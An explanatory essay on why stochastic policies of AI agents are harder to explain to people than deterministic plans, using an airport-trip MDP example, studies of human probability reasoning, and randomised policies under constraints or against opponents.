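# Communicating AI agents' plans to people: why stochastic policies are harder to explain than deterministic plans

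## Plans, policies and why an agent must show them to people

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. If every action has one certain result, the agent can work out a list of steps in advance, which a person can read. If chance affects the results, a fixed list is not enough, so the agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may meet. Policy communication is the problem of explaining such a rule in a way people can understand and use. Researchers in two fields of AI work on this problem: automated planning, which computes courses of action from a description of the task, and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and reward.

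People most need an account of what an agent will do when they have to decide something before it acts. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) single out the case in which a person must approve a course of action before the agent carries it out, and they add that policies are generally harder to understand than sequential plans. Other people need the account too. Someone who shares a job with a robot has to know which parts the robot will do, and a supervisor has to know what normal behaviour looks like to notice a departure from it. Engineers debugging a system have an easier time because they are willing to learn its internal terms, unlike most managers or travellers who only want to say yes or no.

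*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes a stock-control assistant, built on language models, that offers its user this kind of choice between two policies. One is a neural network that gives an order quantity for any stock position but contains no rule that a manager could read. The other is a two-number rule familiar to practitioners. With 2 and 11, for example, the shop reorders when stock falls to 2 and orders enough to bring it back to 11. When the network costs less to run, the assistant presents it first, as an "on-demand expert" that the user can consult at any time step. If the user finds this unsatisfying, the assistant describes the simple rule and how much more it costs (20.5% in the example given), and the user picks one of the two.

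In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) argue that a person doesn't learn enough about a policy by consulting it one step at a time. They consider the same offer from a travel assistant. The traveller wants to know whether the policy as a whole suits them, and single instructions can't show them that, even if each one is correct. Sreedharan and colleagues think that handing over the entire policy, with a branch for every contingency, is no better. They argue both points from an example and did not test them on users, but the first seems hard to dispute when a person must approve the policy before the first step.

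Some steps are also difficult or impossible to reverse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. It also describes a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and loses every file on it. If the assistant had shown its intended steps first, the user could have caught the misunderstanding before losing anything. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the AI company Anthropic intends for its models, Askell and Carlsmith likewise want the model to value people's ability to understand and correct its actions.

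### A trip to the airport

A small example illustrates these terms. It adapts a travel domain that Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) wrote for a user study in *Explain It As Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*. The numbers are illustrative.

A phone assistant plans a trip from home to a seat on a plane, and the traveller follows the plan. The traveller walks 15 minutes to the city station. With probability 2/3, the next train is an express, which takes 50 minutes to reach the downtown station; otherwise it is a regular train, which takes 85 minutes. The shuttle from downtown to the terminal and check-in take 15 minutes each. The traveller then waits for the gate announcement, which comes with probability 1/2 after each 15-minute wait. Boarding takes 5 minutes.

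In a deterministic version of the same trip, the express is certain and the announcement always comes after one wait. The trip then takes 15 + 50 + 15 + 15 + 15 + 5 = 115 minutes.

The original domain has eleven actions, four of which have chance results. The version here leaves out luggage, security, the time spent catching a train and chance events during the train ride. It keeps the traveller's single cash voucher, which the shuttle requires. A taxi from home to the downtown station would take only 15 minutes, but it would use up the voucher.

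### States, plans and policies

A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that the agent's decision depends on. "Checked in, no gate yet" is a state of the airport trip. It doesn't include how long the traveller has waited, because the chance of an announcement in the next quarter of an hour is 1/2 no matter how long that has been. Planning researchers usually write a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action has conditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects that make some facts true and others false. Taking the shuttle requires being downtown with the voucher; afterwards the traveller is at the terminal and the voucher is gone.

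A plan is a fixed sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. For the deterministic trip, the plan is to walk, ride the express, take the shuttle, check in, wait once and board. In the stochastic trip, the same plan fails the first time a regular train arrives or the gate announcement is late. *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Planning* (2014) states that an agent that knows only the probabilities of its actions' consequences cannot plan a simple sequence of actions.

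The agent can instead have a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it may reach. For the airport trip, the whole policy fits in a table.

| State | Action | What can happen | Average minutes still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, with voucher | Walk to the city station | Arrival after 15 minutes | 141⅔ |
| At the city station | Take the train that comes | Express (2/3) or regular (1/3) | 126⅔ |
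| On the express | Ride to downtown | Arrival after 50 minutes | 115 |
| On the regular train | Ride to downtown | Arrival after 85 minutes | 150 |
| Downtown, with voucher | Take the shuttle | Arrival after 15 minutes | 65 |
| At the terminal | Check in | Done after 15 minutes | 50 |
| Checked in, no gate yet | Wait 15 minutes | Announcement (1/2) or none (1/2) | 35 |
| Gate known | Board | On the plane after 5 minutes | 5 |

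The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each result of each action in each state, and costs (or, in reinforcement learning, rewards). The airport trip also has a fixed starting state and a goal at which the process stops.

A trace is one complete run of a policy, with every chance event settled. One trace of the airport policy is an express followed by a single wait, which takes 115 minutes and has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Another is a regular train followed by three waits, which takes 180 minutes and has probability 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24. If every probability in the model were 1, the policy would have only one trace and would amount to a plan.

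The reachable states are those that can occur when the agent follows the policy from the starting state. "Downtown, without a voucher" is a possible state, but this policy never leads there, so the table has no row for it. Leaving out unreachable states matters more as problems grow. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati's poster for *TLdR* presents a travel domain with 30 facts, each true or false, which allows 2³⁰ (more than a billion) combinations. The policy for the trip covers 100 states.

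The last column of the table needs a definition of its own. The cost-to-go of an action is the average cost still to come if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The reward version of the same quantity is the Q-value, and the letter Q is common for both. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [C(s, a, s′) + J(s′)],

where the sum runs over the states s′ that may follow, P is the probability of each, C is the cost of the step, and J(s′) is the average cost from s′ onwards under the policy. The wait for the gate shows how this works when a state can lead back to itself. Let w be the average time until the announcement. The first wait takes 15 minutes, and half the time the traveller is then exactly where they were before, so w = 15 + w/2, which gives w = 30. Boarding adds 5, hence the 35 in the table. At the city station the calculation is 2/3 × 115 + 1/3 × 150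 = 126⅔, and the walk brings the total from home to 141⅔ minutes.

That is 26⅔ minutes more than the deterministic trip. The risk of a regular train adds 11⅔ minutes and the uncertain announcement adds 15. Cost-to-go also applies to actions that the policy does not choose, which makes it useful for comparing alternatives. The taxi gets the traveller downtown sooner than any train could, but its cost-to-go is infinite because no later actions can get the traveller to the plane without a voucher.

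### Chance in the world and chance in the agent

"Stochastic" means subject to chance. The literature applies the word to both environments and policies, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can have different results, each with a probability. The trains and the gate announcement make the airport trip stochastic in this sense. The policy in the table involves no chance, so two travellers who follow it will always do the same thing in the same state. Any difference in how their days turn out comes from the trains and the airport.

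A randomised policy gives probabilities over actions, so the agent's own choice is a matter of chance. A traveller might toss a coin when a regular train arrives, and board on heads or let it go on tails. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses notation that separates chance in the agent's choice from chance in the environment. The probabilities of the next state belong to the description of the environment, while a policy assigns each state either one action or a probability distribution over actions. Either kind of chance can occur without the other. An agent that tosses coins is unpredictable even if every action has a certain result.

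The word "stochastic" can cause confusion because reinforcement-learning and planning researchers use it differently. In reinforcement learning, a "stochastic policy" chooses actions according to probabilities. In "stochastic planning", chance affects what happens in the world, but the policies researchers compute mostly pick one definite action per state. Chance in the world is enough to make a policy harder to communicate than a plan, and randomising the agent's choices adds a separate difficulty.

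### What the agent will do, and why

A traveller who looks at the airport policy might ask why it ignores the taxi, and the answer is the voucher. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat questions like this, such as "why this plan?" or "why not that one?", as the core of explanation in planning. A good answer lets the person check that the chosen plan has the property claimed for it, such as the lowest cost, or that the alternative fails or does no better.

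But the traveller could only ask about the taxi after learning that the policy goes by train. An agent has to communicate what it will do before it justifies doing it, and Sreedharan and colleagues designed the summaries in *TLdR* for that earlier step. Once people have an outline of the policy, they can object to a part of it or ask for more detail there. An agent can also justify a policy without communicating what it will do. Suppose the assistant proves to the traveller that no other policy has a lower average time. By the usual standard this fully justifies the policy, but it leaves out that one trip in three involves the slow train. A traveller with a meeting after the flight might well prefer to know that, and might reject the policy because of it.

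Explanations also differ in what they explain. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action in a given situation. The question "Why am I on the slow train today?" is about one run that has already begun. Someone who has to approve the policy in advance doesn't know which run will occur, so they need an explanation that covers all possible runs, or at least an honest indication of how the runs vary.

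### Two families of summary

A policy summary is a short account meant to give a person an overall idea of a policy without listing it. Sreedharan and colleagues recognise two general strategies for producing one.

The first is abstraction, a simplified description that treats several states, or several steps, as one. It might merge the states "on the express" and "on the regular train" into "on a train", since the traveller's next move is the same in both. It might also reduce the trip to a few milestones (downtown, the terminal, the gate) and leave out the steps between them. Both descriptions are shorter than the table, but they omit the 35 minutes that separate the two trains.

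The other strategy is to select some representative states, show the action the policy takes in each, and leave the reader to infer the rest. From "checked in, no gate yet: wait", most people will correctly guess what to do if there is still no gate 15 minutes later. This method relies on what the reader already knows, and according to the book, most of this work assumes that the person understands the task correctly. A reader who has not heard about the voucher could see "downtown: take the shuttle" and reasonably conclude that the way to get downtown is by taxi. *TLdR* avoids selected states because Sreedharan and colleagues wanted summaries for people who may be unaware of the details of the task, or mistaken about them.

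Not everyone classifies these methods the same way. The *TLdR* poster separates simplifying a policy's structure from summarising the policy, and it counts state abstractions as summaries. Saulières also separates summaries from policies in a readable form, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. The distinction has some practical importance because an agent can run a readable policy in place of the original, as the stock-control rule shows, whereas a handful of milestones would leave it without instructions most of the time. With either kind of explanation, if the agent's states consist of sensor readings or a neural network's internal variables, someone has to translate them into terms the reader knows before the explanation is useful.

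## Why a policy is harder to communicate than a plan

A traveller could read all eight rows of the airport policy before leaving home and still not know how the day will go. A plan describes what will happen if the agent's model of the world is right, whereas most of the situations in a large policy won't come up on any one day. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, attribute the difficulty of explaining policies to their "probabilistic and sequential nature". That phrase covers several separate difficulties, and a method that removes one can leave the others in place.

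### Size

Adding ten steps to a plan makes it ten lines longer, but adding a chance event with two outcomes doubles the number of possible runs. A trip to the airport with ten such events has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible runs, which is more than anyone will read.

The policy may be much shorter than the list of its traces if the branches rejoin. Suppose all ten events resemble the arrival of the train, after which the traveller ends up downtown either way. Each event then needs three states, one before it and one for each result, and with the goal that makes 31. If instead every result has a lasting effect, such as a spent voucher or a bag that went on ahead, the number of states doubles at each event, and the policy has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 of them. Even a short task can have a very large number of states. Khan and colleagues built a system that recommends two courses to a student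 in each of three terms, and this three-step problem has 117.4 million states.

Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2022), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, count 4²⁵ possible policies (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) for a five-by-five grid with four moves in each square. Drawing any one of these policies takes only 25 arrows, compared with eight for a shortest path between opposite corners. Those 25 arrows are enough for someone who just wants to look up the next move. A person deciding whether to approve the policy has a harder task, because they have to work out where the arrows lead once chance events intervene.

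### No single story is true

A traveller who asks how long the trip takes would like one number. The walk, the shuttle, check-in and boarding together always take 50 minutes. Adding the train and the waits for the gate gives the following times, with the probability of each in brackets.

| Waits for the gate | With an express | With a regular train |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 minutes (1/3) | 150 minutes (1/6) |
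| 2 | 130 minutes (1/6) | 165 minutes (1/12) |
| 3 | 145 minutes (1/12) | 180 minutes (1/24) |
| 4 | 160 minutes (1/24) | 195 minutes (1/48) |
| 5 or more | 175 minutes or more (1/24) | 210 minutes or more (1/48) |

An assistant that describes only the most likely trace, the express followed by one wait, is wrong two days out of three. The average trip time is 141⅔ minutes, but no trip takes exactly that long. Half take 130 minutes or less, and the rest take at least 145.

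A trip can take more than 150 minutes in two ways. After an express, three waits in a row must pass without an announcement, which has probability 1/8. After a regular train, one such wait is enough, which has probability 1/2. The chance of a trip over 150 minutes is therefore 2/3 × 1/8 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. A traveller who hears "about 142 minutes" and sets aside 150 to be safe will need more time on one day in four.

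The bottom row of the table stands for infinitely many traces, because the traveller can always wait once more and be back in the same state. In most of *TLdR*, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the policy is "proper", meaning that it reaches the goal with probability one. The airport policy is proper, since the chance that there is still no gate after n waits is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. But no number of waits guarantees an announcement, and I suspect most people who hear that a policy is certain to get them to the plane would assume that some number does. The assistant can choose a cut-off and report that 15 announcements in 16 come within an hour, though someone else might have preferred a different cut-off. Real flights also leave at a fixed time. A model that included the departure would need the time of day in its states, so the single row for "no gate yet" would become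 one row for every quarter of an hour.

### Recognising the state

The steps of a plan come in order, so a person following it only needs to remember which step they have reached. Each line of a policy applies under a condition, and the person has to recognise when it holds. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied what happens when people carry out an MDP policy while unsure of the state. In their model, people sometimes mistake one state for another, and sometimes hesitate between several and check again. The probability of checking again is

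b + (1 − b) × m × d,

where d is the chance that the person is hesitating between states with different prescribed actions, m is how often such a doubt leads to a check, and b is the rate of checking without one. In their simulations they set b to 0.05 and m to 0.9. If d is 0.4, for example, the person checks again 39% of the time. If the policy gives the same action in all the states that the person might confuse, d is zero and the rate falls to 5%. Two policies that are equally good for a machine can therefore differ in the hands of a person. Misreadings also introduce chance into the person's actions, so that a policy with one definite action per state becomes, in effect, a randomised policy.

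To test this, the researchers built a small grid in which the colour of each square was the only sign of where a player stood. They first showed 16 people colours for half a second each and asked them to find each one in a numbered list. Participants could ask to see a colour again, and they entered every colour they thought it might have been. They almost never confused distinctive colours, but two shades of green and two of red caused most of the mistakes and repeat looks. The researchers used these answers to compute a policy that took this confusion into account.

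Twenty people then moved through the grid with this policy and with the one that would be best for an agent that never misread a colour. The researchers dropped one person who seemed to be guessing. The others did better with the policy that allowed for confusion, by an average of 1.45 points per run, where reaching the goal was worth 10 (p = 0.0147, one-sided). The study was small, each person contributed several runs, and few real tasks show the state for half a second. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that confusing two states should do harm when the policy calls for different actions in them. A traveller who mistakes a regular train for an express still acts correctly, because the policy is to ride either one downtown, but one who misses the gate announcement keeps waiting when they should board.

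Some states also depend on what happened earlier, so the person has to remember past events. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, gave people simple "bandit" tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. The best procedure was moderately complex, and most people used simpler, often worse ones that required them to track fewer states. When a computer tracked and organised past events for them, they switched to the best procedure. This suggests that people can follow a fairly complicated policy if something else keeps track of the state.

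### Combining the chances

A reader who knows every state and every probability still has to combine the probabilities. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a combination to be too close to that of its parts, overestimating the chance that several events would all happen and underestimating the chance that at least one of several would.

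If a policy has ten independent steps and each goes smoothly nine times in ten, the chance that all ten go smoothly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance of at least one problem is about 65%. A reader with the bias that Bar-Hillel found will estimate the first figure too close to 90% and the second too close to 10%, so the policy will look more reliable than it is. When a policy makes repeated attempts, the same bias should make it look less reliable than it is. The gate announcement has a 1/2 chance of coming after each wait and a 15/16 chance of coming within four waits, so someone whose estimate stays too close to 1/2 will worry more than they need to.

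Later work supports the first half of the finding. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom studied repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. People used different strategies in different situations, but all the strategies led them to overestimate the probability of a conjunction. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) also report frequent overestimates in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*.

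People also commit the conjunction fallacy, a more extreme error in which they rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Cheng, Fong and colleagues retested this with 1,032 people and found the fallacy for "Linda", the fictional woman in the best-known version of the problem. But how often people commit it depends heavily on the case. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports rates of 80% or more for some events, while for others the fallacy is very rare. The Linda problem relies on a personality sketch, so it is a poor guide to how people read a travel policy. Bar-Hillel's gambles are much closer to such a policy. Errors of this kind contribute to the inferential gap, the difference between what the agent can compute about a decision and what the person can work out unaided.

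### Deciding while the outcome is open

A person who would accept a policy if the express comes, and also if the regular train comes, should accept it before knowing which is coming. Decision theorists call this the sure-thing principle. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) argued that people violate it because they are reluctant to think through what each outcome would imply.

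Their best-known example is a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. They asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played it once, and offered them a second round. 69% accepted when they imagined they had won the first round, 59% when they imagined they had lost, and only 36% when they didn't know the result. The same people answered all three versions, at least a week apart.

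This result has not held up well. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, report that Kühberger and colleagues repeated the gamble in 2001 in several forms, including one with real money, and found no significant effect. In their own study of 1,119 people, Broekaert and colleagues found the effect only among the more risk-averse, and only when the questions with a known first result came first. In the reverse order, these people gambled more when they didn't know the result. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, tested 890 people and also failed to reproduce the gamble result. They did reproduce another of Tversky and Shafir's findings, that people will pay to learn an outcome before making a decision even when the outcome should make no difference to it. That finding is arguably closer than the gamble to the position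 of someone who must approve a policy, who may put off the decision even though no outcome would change it.

*Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) provides better evidence that people reason worse when outcomes are uncertain. Participants bid for a company that would be worth one and a half times its current value to them. A bid succeeded if it was at least the current value. In one version, the current value was either 20 or 120, with equal chances. Another version removed chance by using two companies, one with a current value of 20 and one of 120, and applying a single bid to both.

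The arithmetic is the same in both versions. A bid of 20 buys only the cheap company and earns 30 − 20 = 10. A bid of 120 loses 90 on the cheap company and earns 60 on the expensive one, so it loses 30 over the two cases. The values changed from round to round, and in some rounds the higher bid was better.

With a single company of known value, 62.6% of participants consistently made the best bid. With two companies of known value, 41.5% did, and with one company of uncertain value, 19.7% did. Having two cases to consider lowered the share by about 21 percentage points, and not knowing which case was real lowered it by about 22 more. Appetite for risk didn't explain the second drop. When participants wrote advice for a future player, 52.5% of those with two certain companies mentioned all four combinations of bid and value, compared with 26.6% of those with one uncertain company. People who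 don't know which case is real seem less likely to go through the cases at all.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) attributes more of the difficulty to complexity. He compared lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, with riskless versions, such as 10% of $25 for certain, and found that people made the same characteristic errors with both, often to the same degree. In a comment on the paper, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the match came from the 75% of participants who had got a comprehension question wrong. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the errors remain among the other 25% if one looks at the mean rather than the median. It is still unclear from this dispute how much of the difficulty comes from chance itself. In the company experiment, which separates chance from complexity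 more cleanly, about half of the difficulty came from chance.

Either way, going through the outcomes one at a time seems to help. Tversky and Shafir reported that people obeyed the sure-thing principle once they knew what they would prefer under each outcome. Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that several classic mistakes, including overbidding in auctions, arise largely because the usual presentation of a problem doesn't direct people to the relevant contingencies. An assistant could similarly ask the traveller first about a day with the express and then about a day with the regular train.

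### What one run can teach

If a plan assumes that an express train is certain to come and a regular train arrives instead, the plan was wrong. Under the airport policy, a regular train should arrive one day in three, so seeing one is little evidence of whether the policy is good. Suppose the traveller suspects that the assistant has the odds backwards and that regular trains come two days in three. One regular train is only twice as likely under the traveller's theory as under the assistant's.

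A good policy also quite often gives a worse result than an inferior one on a single occasion. Suppose a bus from home to downtown always takes 80 minutes. Walking to the station and taking the train takes 65 minutes on the two days in three when an express comes, and 100 minutes when a regular train comes. The train is the better choice because it averages 76⅔ minutes, but the bus is faster one day in three. Even a traveller who adds up ten train trips and compares the total with 800 minutes for ten bus trips has about a 21% chance of concluding that the train is slower.

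Martínez-Marquina and colleagues gave their bidders no feedback, partly because they expected feedback to teach bidders faster when a company's value was certain. When the value is uncertain, a bad bid sometimes brings a large gain. A run also shows only part of the policy. In the trip with 2,047 states, one run passes through eleven, and watching it shows nothing directly about what the agent would have done in the rest.

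### When the policy is easier to explain

Many policies are shorter than any plan. The stock-control rule in the earlier example (reorder at 2, fill up to 11) covers every possible sequence of sales. Oprea's *Online Appendix for "What Makes a Rule Complex?"* lists rules that work the same way. One is to choose x until the letter a appears, and then choose y for the rest of the round. With ten letters in a round, each either a or b, there are 1,024 possible rounds, and this rule covers all of them. A plan would have to list ten choices and would be right for only some of those rounds.

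Short rules are not always easy, however, even when they involve no chance. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to carry out rules like these and then asked what they would pay to avoid doing so again. He found a substantial aversion to complex rules, which also depended on how he presented the rule and how much practice people had had. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, had people infer deterministic rules from examples and then describe them in words. For one two-state rule, 76% of people worked it out and 69% could describe it. For another two-state rule, the figures were 35% and 20%. These people had to discover the rules themselves, so the result applies mostly to learning a policy by watching it, but it also shows that the number of states isn't enough to predict how hard a rule will be.

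Long deterministic plans are hard to follow too. A list of 300 assembly steps can unfold in only one way, yet few readers could explain why step 140 comes before step 200. Sreedharan and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people break long tasks into subgoals, which helps with plans as much as with policies. They also point out that as a task becomes more deterministic, its policy approaches a single sequence of actions, so there is no sharp line between a plan and a policy that is harder to follow.

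Showing only the next step avoids the problem of size, and it may be the best solution for carrying out a policy. Banovetz and Oprea's participants did well when a computer kept track for them. But someone who has to approve the policy can't see all of it from the next step. "Walk to the city station" would also be the first step of a policy of letting every regular train go and waiting for an express.

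### Branches that matter

These cases suggest that a policy is harder to communicate when more of its branches would change what the reader does or decides. Other branches add little difficulty. For example, the traveller's seat on the shuttle depends on chance, but no one would want the assistant to mention it. The colour-grid study is consistent with this, since in its model confusing two states causes problems only if they lead to different actions. When many outcomes do matter, people seem to stop weighing them all. *Testing models of complexity aversion* (2025), which re-analysed lottery choices and measured complexity by the number of outcomes, found that a model based on rules of thumb described most people best.

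Chance itself still adds some difficulty. In the company experiment, both versions had the same two cases, and both cases mattered, yet people did much worse when they didn't know which case was real. So a policy with two important branches is probably harder to understand than two plans with the same content, and the number of branches can't be the whole explanation.

Which branches matter also depends on the reader. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan et al.) gives the example of a physician who explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to a colleague. A traveller who only follows the assistant's instructions can ignore the difference between the trains. A traveller who has to be on the plane within 150 minutes can sort the infinitely many traces into those that meet the deadline and those that miss it, and the chance of meeting it is 3/4. If this traveller could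 still rebook from the train, the difference between the trains would matter again, because the chance of missing the deadline is 1/8 on the express and 1/2 on the regular train.

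## Policies that choose their actions at random

The airport assistant always takes the same action in a given state, and in an ordinary MDP it never has a good reason to do otherwise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) restates the theorem that, with a single objective, some policy that assigns one action to each state is optimal. Choosing randomly between two actions has an average cost between the costs of the two, so always taking the lower-cost action is at least as good.

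An agent may need to choose its actions at random when its average risk is limited or when an opponent can learn its habits. Some agents also act at random because of how developers trained them or because they have too little memory.

### A limit on average risk

Suppose a traveller can take one of two routes to the airport. Route A takes 60 minutes, with a 20% chance of missing the flight. Route B takes 100 minutes, with no chance of missing it. The traveller's employer accepts a risk of at most 10%. An MDP with a limit like this on a second quantity is called a constrained MDP.

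If the assistant picks route A with probability p, the average time is 60p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 40p minutes, and the chance of missing the flight is 0.2p. The limit requires p to be at most 1/2. Since the average time falls as p rises, the best value is 1/2, which gives 80 minutes and a 10% risk. The only fixed choice within the limit is route B, which takes 100 minutes, so tossing a coin saves 20 minutes on average.

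Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give a similar example with a third option. An agent must make a journey as cheaply as possible, using on average at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time. Moving slowly costs 1 unit of money and uses 1 of fuel and 7 of time. Moving fast costs 5 units of money and uses 9 of fuel and 2 of time, so each speed breaks one limit. Moving slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4 meets both limits on average, at an average cost of 2.6 units of money. A medium speed would meet both limits on every journey but costs 7 units of money.

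Schmalz and Trevizan think many people would still choose the medium speed in practice. Aviation rules may forbid random choices, agents that randomise are hard to coordinate, and it is harder to hold anyone accountable for what those agents do. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, asks the reader to imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. According to the multi-objective survey, tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may also be inappropriate. However, *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses randomised policies to assign treatments in trials.

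*Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) compared fixed and randomised policies on problems in which the agent sees only part of the state, and the fixed ones did substantially worse in some settings. Fixed policies are also harder to compute. Efficient methods can find the best randomised policy, but finding the best fixed one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. McMahan showed that for several common kinds of constraint, an efficient method can find a fixed policy that is close to the best.

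A few limits require only a little randomness, which makes the resulting policy easier to explain. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, the agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. A policy with thousands of states and one limit may need to randomise in only one of them. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) similarly shows that when later costs count for less, some optimal policies keep the amount of randomisation in any run within a bound set by the number of limits.

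*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* shows that with a single limit, alternating between actions in a fixed pattern is also optimal in the long run, so the agent doesn't have to choose at random. This wouldn't help someone who flies only once, but a frequent flyer could take route A on odd trips and route B on even ones, and the assistant could then give a reason for every trip.

When the limit applies also matters. An employer who sends out 100 travellers can expect about ten missed flights, which is the agreed limit, but each traveller on route A faces a 20% risk. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies agents that must stay within the limit at the start and at every later point, and proves that some fixed policy is then optimal. Under that stricter rule, the assistant could never send anyone by route A. A reader who objects to the coin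 may actually be objecting to a limit that holds only on average.

### Opponents who learn the pattern

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that chooses at random where to put road checkpoints. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that attackers can watch a fixed schedule and then plan around it. In one of the paper's examples, the police can staff two of three sites, one of which is much less valuable than the others. ARMOR might choose the two more valuable sites 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. It then draws one pair and shows the officers only that pair.

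The officers need to know the result of the draw but not the probabilities. It is safe for attackers to know the probabilities, because the program computes them on the assumption that attackers will work them out. Announcing them can even help the defender. In a small game that Pita and colleagues work through, the first player earns 2 when both sides choose at once, but an average of 3.5 after committing to an even mixture that the opponent knows.

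The result of the draw has to stay secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that if the attacker sees it before choosing a route, randomising gains the defender nothing over the best fixed choice. A security agency can therefore explain its rule in public but can't say where tomorrow's checkpoint will be. Taking turns, which works for the frequent flyer, fails here because an observer can learn the pattern. The airport police had previously alternated their checkpoints in this way.

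### Training and poor memory

An agent that learns by trial and reward has to try actions whose value it doesn't yet know, so many training methods have it choose at random, and some add a reward for varied behaviour. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) describes adding noise to a deterministic policy during training and switching it off before use, because real applications often require a fixed policy for reliability, safety and traceability. If developers leave the noise in, the best explanation for a strange action may be that training left it with some probability of being chosen.

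Randomness can also make up for missing memory. *Who Let the Guards Out* (Lang, Štěpánek and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard who patrols a long corridor and, at each intersection, can't remember which way she came. If she always turns right at a given intersection, she will never get past it to the left. If she tosses a coin each time, she eventually reaches both ends, but with n intersections she needs (n + 1)² steps on average to get from one end to the other. With four intersections that is 25 steps, compared with 5 for a guard who remembers her direction. More generally, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports that randomised policies usually do far better than fixed ones when the agent has much less memory than the task needs. Giving such an agent more memory can make it more predictable, but it also adds states to explain.

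### "Why route A today?"

The traveller took route B yesterday, and today the assistant picks route A. The state is the same on both days, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Comparing cost-to-go doesn't explain the random choice either, although it answered the question about the taxi. Some planning methods, including one that Schmalz and Trevizan test, replace a limit on a quantity with a penalty for using it up. Suppose a missed flight counts as 200 extra minutes. Route A then counts as 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 100 minutes, the same as route B. With a smaller penalty the assistant would always choose A, and with a larger one it would always choose B. Mixing makes sense only if the penalty makes the two routes tie, and then the assistant has no reason to prefer either.

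The policy picks each route half the time because always taking route A would mean missing one flight in five, and always taking route B would add 20 minutes to the average trip. A truthful answer has to describe this rule and say that the coin came up A. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues) explains policies by how their properties depend on one another, which suits a question like this. Here the dependency is that any mixture of the two routes with at most a 10% risk takes at least 80 minutes on average.

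The answer should also give the risk on today's route. The risk was 10% before the toss, but a traveller who knows they are on route A faces 20%, and someone with an important meeting may want to refuse. If travellers refuse route A every time, the policy becomes "always B" and the 20-minute saving disappears. The person approving the policy therefore has to accept the rule before the toss, including the days when it gives them the worse result. ARMOR has the same problem because officers can override its schedules. It warns them when they force a very unlikely combination or forbid a very likely one.

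### Reporting only the likeliest action

A common shortcut is to leave out the probabilities and report only the agent's most likely action. If that action has probability 0.6, the report will be right 60% of the time. Over ten independent choices like this, an average of four will differ from the report, and the probability that all ten match it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

The shortcut can also misstate the time and the risk. If the employer raises the limit to 12%, the assistant picks route A with probability 0.6, and the trip takes 76 minutes on average. "Takes route A" describes a 60-minute trip with a 20% risk, which understates the average time and exceeds the risk limit. An engineer who made the agent always take its most likely action would build that forbidden policy. Montenegro and colleagues avoid this kind of problem by working out conditions under which switching off the noise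 leaves the best deterministic policy that meets the limits.

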